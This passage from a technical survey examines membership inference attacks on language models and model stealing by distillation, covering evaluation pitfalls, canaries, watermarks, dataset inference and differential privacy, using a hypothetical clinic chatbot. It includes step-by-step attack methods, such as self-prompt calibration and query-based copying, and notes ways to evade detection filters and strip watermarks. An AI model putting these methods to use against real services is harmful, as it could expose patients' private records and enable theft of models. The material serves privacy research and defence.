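*SoK*, a survey of the field by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), identified at least ten new attacks that researchers had tested on such data. Earlier work by some of the survey team shows how hard the problem is to fix. They had built a dataset from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and matched members and non-members by original publication date. A word-counting classifier still separated the groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.997) because the library had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files. After they cut the first and last tenth of each book,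 the AUC was still 0.889. The books that went online later contained fewer racial slurs and old spellings.

A random split made before training avoids these differences. The Pile, a public training collection, has such a split, and the word-counting classifier did little better than guessing on texts taken directly from it. But some of the Pile's non-members share long passages with members, and removing those non-members can bring the bias back. When researchers discarded every non-member with more than 20% overlap, the rest were so unusual that the classifier reached an AUC of 0.783 on medical papers and 0.860 on computer code.

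Making non-members by editing members causes another problem. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, changed one word in sentences from six classic novels, then compared the loss on the original and altered versions in two families of open models whose training texts anyone can search. The original had the lower loss in over 90% of pairs. But the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once in the training data or a hundred times, so it mainly reflected the novelist's better choice of word. A novelist therefore can't prove that a company trained on her book by showing that its model assigns her sentences a higher probability than altered versions.

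### What stronger attacks changed

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used the Pile's random split to test five attacks, including the loss, zlib and Min-K% scores, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. They attributed the weak results to training on a huge amount of text for only about one pass, and to overlap between members and non-members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member Wikipedia text also appeared somewhere in the training data.

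Membership inference can find a weak trace of training in pre-trained language models, although the earlier results seemed for a time to show that it does not work on them. LiRA, using many reference models, found such a trace in experiments by Hayes and colleagues. Attacks that use only the target model still do poorly. When Meeus and colleagues ran five newer ones on a Pythia model, none did significantly better than guessing.

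*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measures that trace most clearly. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open model for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and training recipe. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty. Then they repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training with one randomly chosen document from each pair inserted. The institute's released model was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it shows how the model would have behaved without them.

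Training on a document once raised its average log-probability per token by only 0.022 more than its partner's. With the institute's model as the reference, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of candidates were members, fewer than one in 25 flagged documents would be a member. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text raised the detection rate to 16.5%, and also adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each token raised it to 31.4%. The researchers added these refinements after setting their original plan, so they need confirmation on other models. Attacks without a reference had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57.

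The experiment also confirms that the investigator needs comparison letters. Training the model on scientific papers made similar papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted more probable, by 0.042 per token. That increase was larger than the additional increase from training on a paper itself.

Findings on repetition differ more sharply. Nik Khah found that the loss test did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies in the training data than on those with fewer than ten. In the OLMo experiment, between four and eight exposures were enough to detect most papers at a 1% false positive rate. But Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words and no reference model, while the OLMo experiment used whole papers and could compare the model with an almost identical one. A tester therefore learns little from the number of copies without also knowing the length of the text and the quality of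 the reference model.

### Whether a membership test can prove training

An attacker's guess can harm a patient's privacy even if it is only probably right. A novelist suing a company for training on her book has to convince a judge that the test would rarely accuse a company that had not used it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that she cannot do this for a commercial model.

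Their argument turns on what the false positive rate means in her case. The relevant rate is the probability that the company's model would look guilty if the company had trained it on everything else but her book:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big]$$

Here $D_0$ is the training data without the novelist's book $x$, $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$, $T$ is the test score, and $S$ is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. Measuring this would require retraining the model without the book, probably many times. The novelist doesn't know the rest of the data or how the model was trained, and she couldn't afford the training.

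The test's false positive rate for one author's book can differ from the rate measured on other books that the company did not use. Suppose that, without training on her book, half of all training runs would by chance give it a loss of 0 and half a loss of 1, while every other unseen book always gets a loss of 1. A test that accuses the company when the loss is below 0.5 has a false positive rate of 50% for her book, but the rate measured on the other books is zero.

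Comparing the published text with unpublished alternatives doesn't solve the problem either, because publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model trains on that as well. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because it learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites.

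*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, which an accused company could demonstrate in court. Duan and colleagues found nearly the reverse on language models, where changing a few tokens of a member made attacks classify it as a non-member. Either result would help the defence, since both suggest that the test does not reliably show whether the model was trained on the particular text the owner claims.

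#### Tests that do give a valid error rate

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, and two of them require the owner to act before publishing.

The owner can insert a *canary*, a string chosen at random from a large set $\mathcal{X}$. The novelist might make a list of 10,000 meaningless strings, draw one and hide it in the web page that carries her book. Later she ranks all 10,000 by their loss under the company's model, and makes her accusation only if the hidden string is among the lowest $k$. If the company did not train on the page, then

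$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

For any model, only $k$ strings can occupy the lowest $k$ places, so a random draw picks one of them with probability $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With $k = 100$, the false positive rate is at most 1%, and the test requires no retraining. The argument fails if the draw was not random or if other people copy the string, so she should keep a dated record of the draw and hide the string from readers.

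A valid test can still miss most violations. Meeus and colleagues examined random sequences that some of the team had earlier inserted into the training data of CroissantLLM, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. Comparing it with a reference model gave an AUC of 0.542 for sequences repeated 10 times and 0.704 for those repeated 1,000 times, so a single hidden string would probably leave too little trace to detect.

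A *watermark* spreads the random choice through the whole text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in two and slightly favours words from one half. A model trained on enough of this text will favour the same words, and the owner can calculate how unlikely this preference would be by chance. The method is better suited to text written with a program's help than to a novel.

The remaining kind of evidence is verbatim extraction, which needs no preparation. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage, coincidence is a very poor explanation because so many other continuations were possible. Writers can use this method for books already in print, but only if the model reproduces passages from them.

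#### The best reply

The OLMo experiment partly answers the argument, although Banaei and colleagues present it as complementing such criticism. It shows that someone who can follow an open training recipe can approximate the missing comparison. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order gave 92% of the exact twin's advantage over guessing. The trace also survived the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, with 89% of the average effect remaining.

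Evidence also adds up across documents. With a close reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With only the model's published earlier version as the reference, it took 87 pairs. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore much better placed to detect training on its work than an author with one book.

This reply does not help the novelist's case against a closed commercial model, because she has no training recipe to follow and nobody chose at random which of two matched novels the company would use. Her result could still justify a demand to see the company's training records, which would settle the question directly.

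The objection also doesn't apply to providers testing their own models, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The clinic can set aside a random 1,000 of its 20,000 documents before fine-tuning and use them as non-members. It then knows whether each record was in the training data. It can also fine-tune again without a particular letter to measure that letter's effect.

### Checking a stolen copy

The rival firm can test its copy at any time, but it can still misread the result. It should measure accuracy on questions that have known answers and were not in its training prompts. It should measure agreement with the target separately, because two good models agree most of the time even when neither is a copy of the other.

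Suppose the clinic's chatbot answers 90% of four-option questions correctly, and an unrelated model answers 80%. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will choose the same answer about 73% of the time. Agreement on the questions the chatbot gets wrong is more informative. The unrelated model would match only about 7% of those wrong answers, so a copy that matched 40% would have picked up something specific to the chatbot, or to a source both models learned from.

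Free-text answers also need an upper limit for comparison, which is how often the chatbot gives the same answer when a question is repeated. If it gives the same dosage advice on only 85% of repeated questions, a copy that matches it 83% of the time is close to that limit.

Neither measure shows how much the copy gained from the target. To find out, a tester needs a control, which is a second model that starts from the same base model and trains for just as long on the same questions, but with answers from another source, such as human experts or an open model. Suppose the base model scores 55% on a medical exam, the control 68%, the copy 74% and the target 80%. Of the copy's 19-point gain over the base model, 13 points came from practice on medical questions and only 6 from the target's answers.

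#### A copy that sounds right

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) showed how a weak test can exaggerate what a copy has learned. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written them, and rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

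But on standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and coding, the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, even when trained on more ChatGPT data. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers whose errors a non-expert would not notice. In one example, the copy's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

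Copying a narrow skill worked much better. After training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, the copies came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that type. The base model was an adequate control for the broad copies, which had not improved on it, but it is a weaker control for the narrow ones because some of their improvement may have come from practice with short factual answers from any source.

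Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps more than further imitation. By 2026, thieves could start from open models that were far stronger than the LLaMA models of 2023 and already had much of the knowledge that copies built on LLaMA lacked. They can also train on worked reasoning, which teaches a method as well as a style. In an early example, Huang and colleagues improved a model's mathematics by training it on o1's outputs. OpenAI's experiment on exact reasoning traces suggests that the form of the outputs matters too. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a copy has only the target's style. But a stronger base model also makes the control more important, because more of the copy's ability may have come from the base model.

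### Questions to ask about a reported success

| Question | For membership inference | For model stealing |
|---|---|---|
| How does the tester know the right answers? | A random draw before training decided which records were members, or the tester has the training records | The test questions have known answers and were not used to train the copy |
| What happens without the target? | A classifier that sees only the texts does no better than guessing | A control student trained on other answers scores clearly lower than the copy |
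| Which figures support the claim? | The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or less, and the number of non-members tested | Accuracy and agreement, reported separately, with the target's agreement with itself |
| How far does the result apply? | To one record or a collection, with a stated share of members among the candidates | To one skill or many, with the base model named |

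## Using one attack to carry out or detect the other

The strongest membership tests need a reference model that resembles the target but was never trained on the candidate record. Outsiders rarely have one, but an attacker can use model stealing methods to make one. A copied model can also carry traces of the original's training data. Providers can use membership tests to detect stealing by checking whether a suspected copy was trained on their model's outputs.

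### Building the reference from the target's own text

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, have the target write the reference model's training data. Against the clinic's chatbot, the investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Collect short openings of texts about health from any public source.
2. Ask the chatbot to continue each one, and keep the continuations.
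3. Fine-tune the chatbot's base model on the continuations. The result is the reference model.
4. Reword the applicant's letter slightly in many ways, and compute the probability of every version under both models.
5. Compare how much the rewording lowers the probability under the chatbot with how much it does so under the reference.

A model thief would take the same first three steps. The reference model learns the clinic's subjects and style, which appear in all the continuations, but little about any single letter. If the chatbot reproduces parts of the letter in step 2, the reference model learns those too, and the gap between the models shrinks.

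With the sign arranged so that a high score suggests membership, steps 4 and 5 compute

$$D_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x) - \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(p_\theta(\tilde{x}_n^{+}) + p_\theta(\tilde{x}_n^{-})\big), \qquad \text{score}(x) = D_\theta(x) - D_{\hat{\theta}}(x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the chatbot and $\hat{\theta}$ is the reference. Each pair $\tilde{x}_n^{+}$ and $\tilde{x}_n^{-}$ contains two rewordings that move the text's numerical representation in opposite directions. If the original wording is at a small peak in probability, both rewordings are less probable. Fu and colleagues argue that training creates such peaks well before a model *overfits*, which is when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

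They fine-tuned four open models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA-7B, on three collections of encyclopedia and news text. Averaged over all twelve combinations, the results were:

| Attack | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.584 | 1.2% |
| Reference model fine-tuned on similar real texts | 0.749 | 13.9% |
| Self-prompt calibration | 0.924 | 46.9% |

The attack worked about as well with 1,000 continuations as with 10,000, and openings on unrelated subjects lowered its performance by at most 3.6%. The investigator would therefore need far fewer queries than the rival firm, but would still need a base model to fine-tune and the chatbot's log-probabilities for the letter.

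A later test gave much weaker results. *Privacy Evaluation Benchmarks for NLP Models* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2024) ran the attack on Llama 2 and Qwen models fine-tuned on Chinese clinical-trial texts and medical searches. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.583 to 0.761 and averaged 0.667, compared with an average of 0.619 for using the loss alone. The attack beat the loss in all six comparisons, but by far less than Fu and colleagues had found. Medical searches are usually short, which may explain part of the difference.

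### Running the membership test on a copy

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker copies the target model and runs membership inference on the copy. The attacker can see all of the copy's scores, so the attack can be used even when the target's interface returns only labels or plain text. The attacker builds the copy using texts other than the candidate, then compares the candidate's loss under the copy with the losses of known non-members.

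An attacker can make a good copy of a model using only the labels it outputs. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied services built on BERT, an early language model from Google. Their copy of a sentiment classifier was right 91.3% of the time when trained on labels and 91.4% when trained on full probabilities.

A good copy may still be useless for membership inference, because it never trained on the candidate record. The attack can succeed only if the target's answers to other questions carried some trace of that record. Huang, Wang and Chen chained the two attacks on BERT models and measured how often the membership guess was right, where guessing at random gives 50%:

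| Task of the target model | Membership attack on the target | Same attack on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 66.2% | 50.8% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 82.9% | 56.3% |
| Sorting news by topic (AG News) | 55.7% | 51.0% |
| Rating reviews (Yelp) | 54.0% | 50.6% |

On average, then, copying removed most of the signal. A copy was more useful as a practice model. When the attacker had only data from another field, some membership attacks did no better than guessing. The researchers then trained a copy on the target's answers to those data and used it to learn how such a model responds to members and non-members. Using what they learned to attack the real target raised the success rate to as much as 70%.

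The same paper also used a membership test to select queries for model stealing, training the copy only on those that looked most like the target's training data. This improved the copy in three of eight comparisons, by at most 2.2 percentage points, and made it worse in the other five.

### What a copy reveals about the original's training data

Because the attack did so poorly on copies, Huang, Wang and Chen suggest that an owner could protect the training data by publishing a copy instead of the original. However, an average close to 50% can hide a few records that remain fully exposed.

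Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested how well distillation protects individual records in a teacher model's training data. They trained students on teachers' answers to separate inputs, so no student saw the teacher's own data. To adapt LiRA, they trained many teacher–student pairs, some with a given record in the teacher's data and some without, and compared how the students responded to that record. Distillation lowered the attack's average success, but for 5% of the records the success rate fell by less than 8 percentage points on a set of images and less than 4 on Texas hospital data.

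One experiment shows how a teacher's predictions can leak information about its training set. The researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the set included a photograph of a red parrot by looking only at the teacher's predictions for ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds, but most of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher rate them as slightly more bird-like.

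A letter about an unusual reaction to metformin might similarly shift the clinic's chatbot's answers to every question about the drug, and the rival's copy would learn the shifted answers. Anyone with the copy could then test it for traces of the clinic's patients, and the clinic couldn't log or limit their queries. Jagielski and colleagues point out this consequence of model stealing.

There are reasons to expect a smaller leak from a chatbot. A student can't contain more information about the teacher's data than the teacher does, and these students learned from full probabilities, which carry more information than text. When the researchers made the teacher's probabilities much sharper, and so closer to plain labels, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell to about a quarter. The only language models in the study were also very small.

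Three more recent studies tested distillation in language models:

- *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares 12 teacher–student pairs. Three attacks had similar overall accuracy on teachers and students, but the students protected members of the pre-training data less well.
- *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that for 11.35% of samples, the student had memorised exactly as many tokens as the teacher. This doesn't mean that the student could recite 11% of the private data, because equal counts can both be low.
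- Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied on-policy distillation, where a developer may show the teacher private records to improve its feedback on the student's answers. The student's freshly generated answers could reveal which records the teacher had seen, even when the loss on a fixed answer gave little sign of it.

The clinic should therefore run membership tests on any distilled version of its chatbot before releasing it, and check the results for the most exposed records as well as the average result.

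### A membership test for nonsense queries

Membership methods can also help a provider detect model stealing while it is happening. Krishna and colleagues copied BERT services by sending them random words, such as a meaningless passage followed by a meaningless question. Their copy of the sentiment classifier took 67,349 such queries, at an estimated cost of $62, and reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the original. On a question-answering task, the copy scored 79.1 out of 100 and the original scored 90.6.

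One defence used a classifier, trained on the service's internal signals, to separate real queries from fake ones. The service returned a random answer to any query the classifier flagged. The classifier was right about 99% of the time, both on the kind of fake query it had trained on and on fully random words. On one task, its accuracy dropped to 87.4% for real sentences whose words had been shuffled.

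They called this membership inference, but the "real" class included examples the model had never trained on. The classifier detected odd inputs, which honest users also send. If its errors were spread evenly, nearly 1 in 100 honest queries would get a random answer, too many for a medical service. Attackers could also adapt their nonsense queries to get past the filter, or send ordinary questions. The distillation prompts Anthropic described in 2026 were fluent requests for data analysis, so a filter for gibberish would have let them through.

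### Pooling weak signals from many records

A provider that suspects a model on the market is a copy of its own has an advantage over outsiders because it knows its own training data. *Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2021) uses this knowledge to test for copying. A model responds slightly differently to records it was trained on than to new ones, and a copy can inherit this difference. The difference on one record isn't enough to prove copying, so the owner averages over many.

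A simple version scores $n$ training records and $n$ comparable records that the owner held back, then computes

$$z = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{train}} - \bar{s}_{\text{held back}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is an average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the score has an AUC of only 0.55 on single records, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations. With 50 records in each group, $z$ is about 0.9, which is easily due to chance. With 500 it is about 2.8, which an innocent model would reach about once in 400 tests.

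On image classifiers, Maini and colleagues needed as few as 50 private records to conclude with more than 99% confidence that a model had been stolen. One of their methods needs only the labels the model outputs. It measures how much random change it takes for the model to label an image differently. Text can't change by tiny amounts, so the method doesn't carry over directly to language models.

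*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), also by Maini and colleagues, applies the idea to authors. A writer who suspects a company brings the manuscripts to a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, which obtains the model's probabilities and runs the test. Later methods try to do without probabilities:

- *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed dataset and measures how much its answers change on the rest. They change more if the model had trained on that dataset before. The tester must be able to fine-tune the suspect model.
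- *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) needs only the suspect's outputs, but fails if the suspect trained on less than half of the samples.

Any pooled test is weaker if the suspect trained on only some of the records. If the suspect used a fraction $f$ of them, the average gap shrinks to $f$ times its size, and the owner needs $1/f^2$ times as many records for the same confidence. For example, if the suspect used a tenth of the records, the owner would need 100 times as many.

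The calculated false alarm rate also assumes that the two groups differ only in whether the original model trained on them. This holds for letters that the clinic set aside at random before training, but not for a novelist's discarded drafts.

### Marking the outputs so that a copy carries the mark

A watermark lets the owner check a suspect model for behavior that an independently trained model would show only by chance. Krishna and colleagues tested an early kind, in which the service returns wrong answers to 0.1% of queries and records them. On the sentence-comparison task, a copy trained for three epochs repeated 52.8% of the wrong answers, and one trained for ten epochs repeated 87.2%. A copy trained on unmarked answers gave the same wrong answers only 2.8% of the time. The watermark barely changed the copy's accuracy, so a thief would be unlikely to notice it by measuring accuracy.

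With about 390 marked answers, an unmarked model would match about 11 of them and the three-epoch copy about 207, so a false alarm would be very unlikely. But if the rival sent the clinic's chatbot 50,000 questions, about 50 replies would be deliberately wrong, and patients would get wrong advice at the same rate.

A text watermark avoids this because it only makes the service slightly favour one half of the vocabulary, chosen with a secret key. To check a suspected copy, the provider counts the favoured words in its text under the real key and under 999 other keys drawn the same way. If the provider makes an accusation only when the real key's count is among the ten highest, the false alarm rate is at most 1%, for the same reason as with the novelist's hidden string.

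Mixing other data into the copy's training set makes the preference harder to detect. If a copy chose the favoured half 51% of the time instead of 50%, the difference would be four standard deviations in 40,000 tokens, assuming independent choices. If mixing reduced the figure to 50.1%, the provider would need 4 million tokens for the same four standard deviations. Paraphrasing the answers before training can remove the mark, because it replaces many of the favoured words.

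### Testing for training on another model's outputs

A provider that didn't mark its outputs can treat its logged answers as candidate training records and test whether the suspect model was trained on them. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) adapts membership inference in this way.

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, developed a test that compares a suspect model with two groups of shadow models. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning traces, and the other learns only from reference answers. The tester measures how well the suspect and each shadow model predict the teacher's reasoning, then checks which group the suspect resembles. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B models as suspects, the test identified every distilled suspect at a 2% significance level.

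The innocent models in this design never trained on any other model's reasoning. A real suspect may have trained, with permission, on the reasoning of an openly available model, and might predict the teacher's traces well for that reason. The provider should add shadow models trained that way before relying on the 2% figure. If it ranks the suspect against $m$ innocent models, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so it needs at least 49 innocent models to reach 2%.

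Standard membership scores may not work on distilled reasoning. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports AUCs between 0.435 and 0.474 for five of them, including perplexity and Min-K%, on one distillation dataset, which is slightly worse than guessing. A method designed for distillation data reached 0.855, but it scored only 0.422 at detecting pre-training data, so a tester has to choose a score that suits the kind of training.

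Pooling results across queries helps here as well. In their image experiments, Jagielski and colleagues also tested whether they could find the inputs that a student had trained on. Even without access to the real teacher, they identified up to 1% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With a test that good, a provider with 10,000 logged queries would expect about 100 flags on a student that trained on them and about 10 on one that didn't. The total would therefore prove that the student had trained on the queries, even though no single flag would.

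| Test | What the owner must hold | What it needs from the suspect | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | Training records and comparable records held back at random | Usually probabilities for supplied text | Using only some of the records |
| Stored wrong answers | The list of marked queries | Answers to those queries | Further fine-tuning, or copying the copy with new queries |
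| Text watermark | The secret key | A large amount of generated text | Paraphrasing; mixing in other data |
| Shadow-model test | Logged reasoning and the means to train many models | Probabilities for supplied text | Probably paraphrasing; an unfamiliar base model |

All four tests need some access to the suspect model, so a thief who keeps the copy private avoids them. A positive result also doesn't prove theft, because users post chatbots' answers online and another developer may collect them with other web text. The provider's logs can help to distinguish this from theft, because a deliberate campaign leaves a record of who asked for the answers.

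### Whether a model open to one attack is open to the other

Image classifiers that were more exposed to membership inference tended to be harder to steal. In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) ran both attacks on 20 models, covering five architectures and four datasets, and found a correlation of −0.821 between the attacks' success rates. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) also reports a negative correlation.

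Liu and colleagues attribute the opposing success of the two attacks to overfitting. All 20 models classified their own training images perfectly, but the ResNet18 model trained on varied pictures of animals and vehicles was right on only 52.4% of new images, compared with 90.9% for the one trained on simple clothing pictures. The large gap between training and new images in the first model made its training images easy to recognise. It also made the model hard to copy, because its behaviour depended heavily on training images that the attacker didn't have. Copies agreed with the original on 52.4% of the varied images and 92.7% of the clothing pictures. Training for longer, up to about 100 epochs, also made membership inference easier and stealing harder.

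Huang, Wang and Chen report the same negative relationship for BERT-sized language models, without giving a coefficient. Their figures for BERT suggest another explanation:

| Task | Target's accuracy on training data | Target's accuracy on new data | Accuracy of membership inference | Copy's accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 97.8% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 54.2% |
| MRPC | 96.4% | 74.3% | 67.0% | 74.8% |
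| AG News | 99.0% | 92.4% | 54.7% | 90.0% |
| Yelp | 99.8% | 95.0% | 53.9% | 95.0% |

Membership inference works better on the first two tasks, where the copies are less accurate, but every copy's accuracy is within four percentage points of its target's. The copies of the overfitted models score badly mainly because the originals do. Agreement between copy and target, which Liu and colleagues measured, is a better test than accuracy of whether overfitting protects a model from theft.

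Nobody appears to have measured the correlation on large language models. Huang, Wang and Chen ran both attacks on Llama 2 and Qwen, but with only one dataset in common, which is too little to show a pattern. The image result may not carry over, because someone copying a language model usually starts from a capable base model. That base model can supply much of the general ability that the attacker would otherwise have to extract from an overfitted target. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, a question-answering copy that started from BERT scored 86.1, while a smaller network without that kind of pre-training scored 58.9 on the same type of queries.

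The clinic could test the relationship on its own chatbot by saving a version after each epoch of fine-tuning. For each version, it would measure the true positive rate of a membership attack at a low false positive rate, and how closely a copy agrees with that version on new questions. Until it has done so, resisting one attack well is no reason to skip testing for the other.

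## Protecting the training data during training

During training, a provider can limit what a model retains from individual records. The methods below are listed from cheapest to most expensive. Only differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, and none stops a rival from copying the model.

### Leaving records out

The surest way to protect a record is to leave it out of the training data. If the clinic removes the applicant's letter before fine-tuning its chatbot, and no other document repeats the letter's contents, the investigator's test can be no more accurate than guessing.

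Deleting only the patient's name protects much less, because the investigator holds the original letter and nearly all of its tokens are still in the training data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found simple anonymisation insufficient.

Leaving records out of the training data means the model learns less, mostly about rare cases. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) cites evidence that when the data contains many kinds of case that each occur only a few times, a model may have to memorise some of them to be accurate. For example, a letter about an unusual drug reaction is easy to link to a patient, but it is also hard to replace.

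### Removing duplicates

A model is more likely to memorise a text with each extra copy in the training data. According to the same paper, earlier researchers found that models trained on deduplicated text regenerate about 10 times less of their training data. Deduplication also sped up training and did not make the models worse at predicting text, so it has few drawbacks beyond the work of finding the copies.

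Deduplication always misses some duplicates. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compares three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on the full C4 collection of web text, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 tokens. The two models trained on deduplicated data memorised less, and the paper attributes what they still memorised to imperfect deduplication. These results concern recitation, and the effect on membership inference may be smaller, since removing near-duplicates barely changed LiRA's AUC in the mild test by Hayes and colleagues.

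Deduplication also leaves facts that recur in different documents. A patient's phone number might appear in ten different letters. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured this risk by inserting email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times. After three epochs, they gave each model the text before a value and checked whether it produced the value. Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, produced none of 50 test values when they were inserted once, 36% when they were inserted five times and 90% at ten times. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none at ten times, but 61.7% at 50. The clinic should therefore count how often each number and address occurs, as well as comparing whole letters.

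### Fewer passes and regularisation

Training for three epochs shows the model every letter three times, even after perfect deduplication. In the experiments on C4, adding just a second epoch clearly raised LiRA's AUC. The clinic can save the chatbot after each epoch and release the earliest version that answers held-back questions well enough. This saves computing but gives up any quality that another epoch would have added.

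*Regularisation* discourages a model from fitting the details of its training data, for example by penalising large parameters or switching off random parts of the network during training. It hinders membership inference, but Liu and colleagues found that it tends to make image classifiers easier to steal.

Clipping gradients can have a similar effect. A record's *gradient* is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that determines how training on that record changes the parameters. Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so no record can have an outsized influence. When Noor and colleagues used clipping alone, Gemma-2-2B produced 40.8% of the values inserted ten times, down from 88.1%. But Gemma-3-1B produced 83.3% of those inserted 50 times, up from 61.7%. Clipping hardly affected the models' accuracy and often improved it, so it is worth trying, but the clinic can't rely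 on it.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares training with a record and training without it. Let $D$ be the clinic's documents and $D'$ the same documents without the applicant's letter. Private training adds random noise, so either dataset could lead to many different models. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set $T$ of possible models,

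$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in T] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, with smaller values setting a stricter limit. The number $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for failure and should be far below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Any test flags the letter for some models and not for others. Let $T$ be the set of models for which it flags the letter. The probability on the left is then the chance of a flag when the letter was in the training data, which is the true positive rate. The probability on the right is the chance of a flag when it was not, which is the false positive rate. So

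$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

This argument does not depend on how the test works, so the limit holds even for an attacker who has the model's parameters, unlimited computing power and every other record in the dataset.

Ignoring $\delta$, which is normally tiny, the limits are:

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.01% false positive rate |
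|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 148 | No limit (148%) | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit (2,981%) | 29.8% |

With $\varepsilon = 8$ and a 1% false positive rate, the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly better. Attacks may still fail in practice, but the provider has to rely on tests to show that.

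A small $\varepsilon$ also limits what the investigator can conclude from a flag. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most about 7.4. If 1% of applicants are patients of the clinic, the probability that a flagged applicant is a patient is at most about 7%, even with the best possible test.

### Training with clipping and noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

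1. Choose a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute each record's gradient $g$ separately.
3. Clip it to a maximum length $C$:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{g}{\max(1,\ \lVert g\rVert / C)}$$

4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the parameters with the result.

An accounting program then calculates the total $\varepsilon$ for all the steps.

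Suppose $C = 1$. A strange letter's gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). A routine letter's gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The strange letter can still influence the model, but the noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular change came from that letter.

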